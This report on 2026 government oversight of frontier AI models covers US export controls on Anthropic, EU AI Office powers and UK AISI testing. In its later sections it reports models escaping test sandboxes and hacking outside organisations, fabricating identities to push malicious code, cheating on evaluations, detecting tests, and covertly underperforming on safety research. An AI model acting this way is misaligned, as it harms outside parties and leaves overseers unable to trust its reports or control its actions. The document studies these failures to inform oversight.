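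Bypassing a safeguard isn't always dangerous. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A bypass that only lets some of these requests through may give an attacker nothing useful, while a "universal" bypass would open up a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic believes that Amazon's technique only let through requests within the margin.

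Officials had no agreed scale for judging which kind they were dealing with. Anthropic has since begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on four criteria:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could discover it.

Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. Such a scale could serve some of the purposes that an agreed trial endpoint served for the FDA in the Makena case. But officials would have to verify the scores themselves, since a developer would prefer low ones.

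Some critics of the order also think Anthropic handled the matter badly. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the claim that the safeguards had failed, but still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when the government asked. A pause of a few days would have harmed the company less than the 18 days of export controls did, and might have prevented them.

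The government could also have set a time limit on its order. Lutnick imposed the licence requirement "until further notice", so it would have continued without further action by officials. The government could have acted just as quickly with an order that expired after ten days, but Commerce would then have had to give reasons for extending it.

### The legal basis and the lawsuit

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises Commerce to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

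Commerce often sends private notices of this kind, known as "is informed" letters, to companies that sell chip technology to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes such letters as routine but the breadth of this one as unprecedented. The regulation concerns particular countries, yet Lutnick's order covered every foreign national, including citizens of America's allies.

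Lawyers also doubt that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the customer receives answers from the developer's computers but never receives the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce treated similar remote use of cloud software as outside its export rules. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would add remote access to those rules, which suggests that its sponsors thought Commerce lacked the power to regulate it.

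The letter also left unclear what Commerce was controlling. Commerce had previously treated a model's weights or source code as possible subjects of export control, but not the model itself. The rules define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. The government's position has some factual support, since a model this good at hacking would plainly interest foreign intelligence services, but that would justify concern about China or Russia more easily than a ban that included Canadians.

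The only lawsuit Mayer Brown mentions concerned Canadians. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion also planned to seek an injunction. The company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it.

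The court therefore never decided whether the order was lawful. Commerce could use the same power again and, if it withdrew the controls within a few weeks, might again avoid a ruling. Anthropic had the strongest reason to sue, but it also needed the government's cooperation. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a public dispute with the administration could have frightened investors.

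Members of Congress also failed to get a public explanation before the controls changed. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick 12 questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what tests the decision was based on, whether Commerce had assessed other models by the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to restore access. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology.

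### What Anthropic had to promise

In practice, the 30 June letter worked as a conditional authorisation. Lutnick withdrew the controls and recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if "circumstances change".

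Anthropic published its own, more detailed list of promises. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give the government early access to the model and its safeguards, and have its engineers available to help the testers. It will notify officials of significant ways around its safeguards, supply computing power for government research, and work towards a common industry standard. These promises resemble the FDA's post-approval conditions, but some take effect before the next release. The government would then see more of the next model while Anthropic still wanted something from the government, which is when the FDA has the most leverage over drug companies.

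Early access did not settle the government's position the first time. Anthropic had worked with the government and others to test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before release. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald, cites a person close to the company who said the government had approved the launch. The finding that changed officials' minds came from Amazon two days after launch. As in the Cruise case, the supervisor learned the decisive fact from someone other than the company it oversaw. Unlike in that case, the company mainly disputed what the finding meant, so officials needed to be able to judge the finding as well as obtain it.

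Several parts of a normal licensing system were missing:

- **Reasons.** Lutnick named the risk of foreign military use but gave no evidence for it in the letter, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).
- **Criteria.** Commerce did not publish what would make a model dangerous enough to restrict, or what would justify restricting Fable 5 again.
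- **A way to object.** The 30 June letter promised no notice, hearing or appeal before new restrictions, as Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out. The firm is hardly neutral, having represented Legion, but its account quotes the letter directly.
- **Equal treatment.** The commitments bind only Anthropic, so other developers do not know whether they must make the same ones.

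California's DMV also suspended Cruise's permits first and offered a hearing later, but it published its reasons and acted under written rules.

The 26 June letter gave Lutnick even more discretion, because he reserved the right to change the list of exempt organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5 through the exemption. After the controls ended, Anthropic still coordinated with the government on which further organisations should receive the model, so officials kept some influence over access even without a licence requirement.

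The government had much more leverage after release than the FDA had over Makena. Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls or rents, so it could cut off every user within hours. It could not have done this if it had published the weights.

The order also applied to Anthropic's own employees. Many were born abroad, and those who were still foreign nationals could not use the models without a licence. Mayer Brown warns that a broad reading of the letter could require licences for foreign employees who develop or maintain AI systems. If Commerce treated an unfinished model as controlled technology, it could in theory use this requirement to slow the model's training. This would be a crude way to make training safer, because the developer could continue even dangerous work with only American staff.

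### OpenAI's staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, the day of the partial exemption for Mythos 5. It had planned to release them openly, but the government asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners. The government had to approve each customer, and OpenAI could start with only about 20, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

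OpenAI had been showing the models to officials for about a month. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed them with Lutnick two days before the launch (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)). The company continued testing during the preview, and on 7 July a source confirmed that the administration had cleared a broad launch (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)). OpenAI released the models to the public two days later.

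OpenAI agreed to the request but argued in its launch announcement that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and businesses. Altman told employees that the company would seek a more sustainable approach for later releases.

This staged launch was in some ways better designed than the action against Anthropic. Officials set the limits before the public had the product, so nobody lost a service they were using, and a few weeks with selected customers could reveal problems on a small scale. The FCA's restricted authorisations rest on the same reasoning. But the FCA publishes its entry conditions and firms agree a test plan in advance, while neither OpenAI nor the government announced what result would end the preview.

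### The dispute over "de facto licensing"

The administration maintains that its scheme is voluntary, but one official told Axios after the Fable 5 takedown that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration. The official said the aim was to ensure that the government's national security systems were well enough protected first.

When Trump signed the executive order, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that it really created an involuntary licensing system. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, he concluded that events had proved him right. His main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get approval.

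*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, reaches a similar conclusion from the political left. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but he objects to a president deciding alone, and in secret, who may use the most powerful models. For example, the administration could in principle give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other. Conner wants Congress to create a power to restrict models temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

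"Licensing" accurately describes the government's treatment of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because Commerce issued a prohibition under a statute and told Anthropic how to apply for permission. GPT-5.6 is a less clear case, since no law prevented OpenAI from launching it as originally planned. But OpenAI had just seen the government remove a competitor's best models in a day, so refusing would have been risky. The government treated OpenAI much like a licence applicant but gave it no written decision that it could have challenged in court.

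A government with this much discretion can also use it to punish a company it dislikes. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Some people therefore suspected that the export controls were retaliation. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 count somewhat against this, because OpenAI was on better terms with the administration and still had to delay its launch. But OpenAI received a request, whereas Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties. The administration attributes this difference to Anthropic's "recklessness", but outsiders cannot check that claim without published reasons.

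Anthropic and OpenAI both say they would accept formal rules. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems. The companies may be sincere about safety, but large developers can also afford compliance more easily than smaller competitors. An informal system may suit them even better, because they can telephone senior officials, which start-ups usually can't do.

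### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by the start of August but did not publish it. An official confirmed this on 3 August without giving details, and the White House planned to discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The administration would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

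The government has good reason to keep the tests secret. If it published the tasks, developers could train their models to score below the threshold without making them less dangerous, and hackers might learn which abilities officials feared most. But the executive order classifies only the benchmarking process. It does not require secrecy about how long the government may keep a model, how officials choose trusted partners, or what a developer can do if it disagrees with a designation. Publishing these rules would reveal little to an attacker.

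Secrecy makes the scheme harder to use as well as harder to criticise. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was pressing Meta in June to join other large developers in submitting models for review. A smaller developer that had not seen the framework could not tell whether its next model would qualify, or plan a release date around the review. Customers could not judge how likely they were to lose a model they depended on.

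The framework was unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and remained so in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what was still unknown by then, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether participating developers may share their models with foreign governments. American developers have released several more powerful models since August. The public cannot tell whether any of them went through the framework, or whether the government asked for changes before release, unless a developer or an official discloses it.

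## The European AI Office's powers over general-purpose models

The European Union regulates frontier models under a published law, the AI Act, whereas the American government restricted Fable 5 without publishing its criteria. Developers must tell the European Commission about their most powerful models, manage the risks and report serious incidents, but the Act does not require a licence to train or release a model. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. By December it was reportedly preparing its first formal investigations, into OpenAI and Anthropic.

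### Notification and the duties that follow

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. A company that has reserved enough computers for a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP already knows that it will cross the threshold. Because such a run can last for months, the Commission could hear about it near the start.

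The developer can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the strict duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, using criteria such as its tested abilities, number of users and access to tools. A developer must wait six months after a designation before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

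Article 52 requires developers to notify the Commission but does not give the Commission the power to refuse permission to train. It also imposes no waiting period, so a developer can begin training the day it notifies the Commission.

Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) explains that developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the computers that hold it. The Commission's list of systemic risks includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Fortune (2026). This list is much broader than the threshold in the American executive order, which depends only on cyber abilities.

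The Act describes these duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to fulfil them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company that had not signed. The Commission promises to trust signatories more and warns other developers to expect more requests for information. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. A company that does not follow the code must show that it meets its legal duties in another way.

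### From documents to fines

The AI Office prefers to start with informal meetings about compliance. The European Commission calls these meetings its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* and says it may use formal powers when the meetings are not enough.

| Power over models | What it allows | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Obtaining the documents developers must keep, and other information needed to check compliance | At the Commission's initiative, or after a reasoned request from its scientific panel |
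| Evaluation (Article 92) | Testing the model, or appointing outside experts to test it | If the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| Measures (Article 93) | Requiring the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | If the developer breaks the rules or the model poses a serious systemic risk |
| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | If the developer breaks the rules intentionally or negligently |

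The AI Office can ask for much more than the summaries that developers send California. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Office to request the model's weights, the computers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer may not impose technical limits that hinder a proper evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which helps keep the test questions secret.

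The same regulation lets the Commission take urgent interim measures before a formal investigation begins, including keeping a model off the European market. This is the closest the Commission comes to refusing a licence, but it has to find an apparent breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage, whereas under a licensing system the applicant has to show that its product is safe enough.

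Fines take longer because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply, and provide access to the evidence. It can also make a developer's promises legally binding and close the matter, as it does in competition cases. Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion.

### Inspections are for AI systems, not models

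The AI Omnibus gave the office further powers, including on-site inspections, binding commitments and periodic penalty payments that accumulate until a company complies, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Agence Europe reported that an earlier negotiating text would have given inspectors access to a company's premises, documents, employees and data, much like competition officials have.

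These powers are part of the office's new role as supervisor of certain AI systems, such as a chatbot whose maker also developed the underlying model. They do not extend its powers over the models themselves. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 92* still provides for access to models "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and does not mention visits. (An API lets one program use another.) Officials could therefore inspect OpenAI's offices in connection with ChatGPT, but could not use that power simply to watch OpenAI train its next model.

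Officials can learn more about a model by running it than by visiting a data centre, which limits what they lose without on-site inspections. But they would still miss what bank examiners and nuclear inspectors learn on site, such as whether engineers follow written procedures.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The Next Web reported that the models were trying to cheat on their evaluation by stealing the hidden answers. Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and broken into three organisations' systems. In September Google reported that a Gemini model had entered three companies'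 systems during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing login details that it treated as part of the exercise.

The office sent its first formal requests for information within about a month of gaining its powers. It asked selected developers how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the security questions covered whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of. The Commission did not name the recipients. A separate set of requests, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies, and some reports confuse the two sets.

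OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents. The office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who would confirm only that officials had requested information and were assessing the replies. The Commission has not concluded that either company broke the law.

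By then almost five months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure. California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits in 22 days, and the US Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in about one day. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Office, because it could not compel anyone to answer until August and, since the tests were over, had no dangerous product to take out of use.

An earlier incident is more worrying for a supervisor that depends on developers' reports. In May, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the report the Act requires. Hugging Face could at least notice that someone had broken into its systems, but if a model escapes and nobody outside its developer notices, the office may never hear of it. In October the Commission's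 scientific advisers warned that many incidents may go unreported.

### Whether the research exemption covers an escape

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applied to these tests. Article 2(8), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before they go on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, but this would rarely help a company preparing a product for sale.

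On a narrow reading, these provisions exclude the incidents from the Act. Euronews reported that the incidents happened before the companies had placed the models on the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. Recital 25, one of the Act's explanatory notes, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, supports his view by extending the exclusion to testing that a company does with a product in mind. The European Commission's public guidance also lists research, development and prototyping before release among the exemptions.

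The Commission now takes a broader view. An official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

Article 52 gives the broader view some support. A developer must notify the Commission when it learns that a model will reach the compute threshold, and it often learns this before training ends and long before a sale. This duty would make little sense if the Act did not apply to any model before release. The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks also apply from the start of the large pre-training run, the main stage of training, until the model's retirement. Someone who holds the narrower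 view could reply that legislators made one exception for notification and left the general exemption in place.

Article 2(8) also has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", but the argument that it covers an agent loose on the internet is weak. Elsewhere the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, designed to gather data, and OpenAI did not intend to test its models on Hugging Face's systems.

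Whether the exemption applies may depend mainly on timing, because it ends when a model goes on the market. The Next Web identified one of the two OpenAI models as Sol, the company's flagship. The exemption would not cover the test of Sol if OpenAI was already selling the same model in Europe at the time, but the company could still rely on the exemption if it was testing an unreleased version. The Commission can determine which version was tested from OpenAI's records.

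For an unreleased model, the narrow reading fits the wording of Article 2(8) better, because the article excludes the activity itself and a test that goes wrong is still a test. The Commission could argue more convincingly that a developer selling a model in Europe had to assess its risks properly, including those that appeared during development. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument works only if the company eventually releases the model. A developer that kept its most powerful model for its own use could still argue that the rules on models never applied to it.

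Even if the Commission wins with its virus comparison, it could not act to prevent an escape, because its power would begin only once the model had affected someone outside. Other laws, including those on computer crime, still apply to research, but they also mostly take effect after the damage is done.

### Staff, outside experts and foreign companies

According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The FAA's office for Boeing had 45 staff overseeing a single manufacturer, and they still did not understand MCAS. A Pour Demain report, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The Omnibus has since given the AI Office more AI systems to oversee.

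The office can hire outside experts to evaluate models, from a standing list or through ordinary contracts. Before appointing them, the Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer in the previous 12 months. This reduces the risk that testers will favour a client. But few people can test frontier models, and many of them have worked with developers, so applying the rule strictly could exclude some of the best.

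A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics, also advises the office. Members serve renewable two-year terms. The panel can formally alert the office to a systemic risk, which can lead to an evaluation, and the Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without advertising the role. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on models escaping their developers' control, according to the European Commission. The panel gives the office expertise that its officials lack, but members have other jobs and cannot follow one developer continuously the way a Federal Reserve team follows one bank.

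The Act covers foreign developers, but the Commission cannot send officials into an American data centre without the cooperation of the company or the US government. If a developer refused access, the Commission could fine it and block its European sales. Blocking sales would seriously harm the company, but also European businesses that use its models. Such businesses lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, when the American order took both models offline. The Commission was assessing the consequences for European users, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026).

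### How much this controls training

The AI Office has more of the information and powers needed to supervise training than any other authority described so far. It may learn of a large training run near its start, can request the model's weights, and can fine companies that withhold information. If its broad reading of the Act is right, it could also request test results during the run and raise concerns with the developer.

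The AI Office could not order a developer to delay a training run. Article 93 lets it require a developer to reduce risks, but the strongest measures concern the model's availability on the market. Officials could warn a company during training that they would block the finished model in Europe. This might persuade a developer that expected large European sales, but it would not prevent the company from completing the run, using the model internally or selling it elsewhere. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider facing restrictions could also say that it had shut the model down and moved to a different one. He suggested that regulators make clear which precautions they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problems.

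Such a precaution would be useful during training and testing, when a model may escape before there is any product to withdraw. Legislators could make the office's authority clear by amending Article 2(8) so that requirements for incident reporting, access and risk reduction apply from the start of a notified run. The office could then supervise the run, but the developer would still not need its permission to begin.

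## What government testers can learn about frontier models

Since August 2026, the European AI Office has been able to demand a developer's model weights. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has no such power, but it has tested frontier models since 2023 with the developers' agreement. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also relies on agreements. In 2026 AISI caught a model attacking a real software project. It also found that newer models often show signs of detecting that they are being tested, which makes their good results harder to trust.

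### Staff, money and legal footing

The British government set up AISI in November 2023 as a research organisation inside its science and technology department. AISI describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. In 2025 it had an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. It advertised salaries of roughly £65,000 to £145,000, which is high for the British civil service, but frontier developers were offering researchers more than $300,000 plus shares. AISI cannot order a company to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault.

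CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department's standards agency, was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It has had far less money than the UK's AISI, and Congress gave it about $10 million for 2024. The ordinary federal pay scale topped out at $195,200 in 2025. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give it access to major new models before and after release.

CAISI's agreements are voluntary, but CAISI belongs to the department that forced Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 and obtained a promise of early access to later ones. AISI has no comparable leverage. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, as Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, citing the Financial Times. Anthropic had never bypassed AISI before, and only American organisations had vetted the model.

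The gap was short, since AISI published results for Mythos 5.1 that autumn and tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. But AISI could not have ended the gap alone. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the American government on wider access, so British officials may have been waiting for decisions from both.

### What testers are allowed to see

"Access to a model" can mean several things, and each answers different questions.

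| Type of access | What testers can do with it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Test the product that customers use | Safeguards may hide what the model could do without them |
| Version without safeguards | Measure the model's full ability, for example at hacking | Results do not show how well the released product is protected |
| Reasoning traces | Read the text a model writes while it works on a problem | The text may be incomplete or misleading |
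| Internal documents | Learn how the developer trained the model and what its own tests found | The developer decides what to write down |
| Weights | Run the model privately, study its internal activity or retrain it | Testers need powerful computers and protection against theft |

AISI often gets the second and third types. When it investigated Mythos 5, it could switch off the filters that block hacking requests and read the model's full reasoning. It had little information about training, so it could describe what the model did much better than it could explain why. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* that training favoured completing tasks over respecting limits, but they call their evidence indirect.

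Governments have the fullest access to models whose developers publish the weights. In 2025, CAISI downloaded models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and tested them as it chose, without asking permission.

### What the institutes have found

Outside testers have been most successful at breaking safeguards. AISI has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested, although the time its staff needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Developers can easily act on findings like these because an attack either works or fails, and they can repeat it.

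It is harder to establish how a model tends to behave. In one of AISI's tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6, and its answers were more likely to misrepresent its own reasoning. AISI cautions that it tests only a limited number of scenarios. A model that behaves well in all of them may still behave badly in one the testers did not anticipate.

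Test scores can also overstate a model's capability, for example when it finds a stored answer instead of solving the problem. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models cheated in all of its capability evaluations. Scores will understate capability if a model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. That error matters more to a supervisor looking for dangerous abilities.

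### The test that reached real people

In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity test in which seven models tried to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It ran the test 122 times, with the developers' hacking filters off and with internet access so that the models could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

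In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's volunteer maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but admits that it was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

AISI had also made mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to believe that it could not solve the task by permitted means. AISI had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need the instruction. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but nobody was monitoring the runs live. AISI's security team noticed only on 28 July, when data left through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped everything within about an hour. AISI has since begun to add live monitoring and tighter control of internet access. A government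 that tests dangerous models therefore needs safety rules for its own laboratory as well as for developers.

The incident also exposed a weakness in the common practice of testing a model by asking what it would do. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the moment before the attack in an offline simulation. They edited Mythos 5's notes on its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

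After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was against the rules. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the notes, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would cause harm, so an examiner who only interviewed them would have passed them.

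### Models that suspect a test

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how often they would attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 per cent, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did.

The apparent rapid improvement may mean that Anthropic's newer models are safer, or that they are better at recognising tests and behaving well during them. In just 2 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility in its reasoning that someone was testing its conduct. The newer models did so much more often, and AISI could not determine which explanation was correct.

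A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent of runs, but in 89 per cent it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have been more careful with people it believed were real. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI's separate study of the model, still describes its behaviour as concerning. Astra sometimes pointed to flaws in the simulation that did not exist, so more realistic tests would not completely solve the problem. Mythos 5 had also called its real targets "personas" in July. A model's belief that nobody will get hurt is therefore a poor reason to disregard what it does.

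AISI returned to the subject in December with *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In 96 per cent of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report on the study, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

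That figure is easy to over-interpret, because the model really was under evaluation and considering that possibility is different from acting on it. Anthropic has tried to measure whether the model acts on it by examining the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 per cent of Anthropic's audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this influence a real choice, compared with 32 per cent for the earlier Opus 5.

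cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Researchers could investigate this by suppressing the internal signals linked to being tested and running the same scenarios again. An outside tester could do this only with access to the model's internals, which is more than a reasoning trace provides.

### What a pass is worth

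Some invented numbers show why this matters to a supervisor. Suppose 5 per cent of new models are unsafe, and a test flags 90 per cent of the unsafe ones and 10 per cent of the safe ones. Now suppose that unsafe models learn to recognise the test, so that it catches only 30 per cent of them. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Test catches 90% of unsafe models | Test catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
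| Unsafe models that pass | 5 | 35 |
| Safe models that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that a model that passed is unsafe | 5 ÷ 860 = 0.6% | 35 ÷ 890 = 3.9% |
| Chance that a flagged model is unsafe | 45 ÷ 140 = 32% | 15 ÷ 110 = 14% |

Before testing, a model had a 5 per cent chance of being unsafe. A pass on the good test cuts that chance to about a ninth of its original value, while a pass on the weakened test hardly changes it. The supervisor receives the same result in both cases.

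Officials would also struggle to measure how many unsafe models their test catches, because they would need models they already know to be unsafe. Researchers can build some by deliberately training a fault into a model, but that fault may be less well hidden than one that developed during ordinary training. Repeating the test would not help much either, because a model that recognised it once would probably recognise it again.

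Even the good test flags about two safe models for every unsafe one. A failed test would be a strong reason to investigate a model, but a supervisor that refused permission after every failure would mostly block safe ones.

### What developers found first

Developers can test a model for months before outsiders see it, and they have made some of the most important recent discoveries. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

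During everyday use, OpenAI's staff saw GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when they gave it certain safety research. The company then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work on making models more capable. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that the model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety version and 16 per cent in the capability version, and did not admit to doing worse work. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right.

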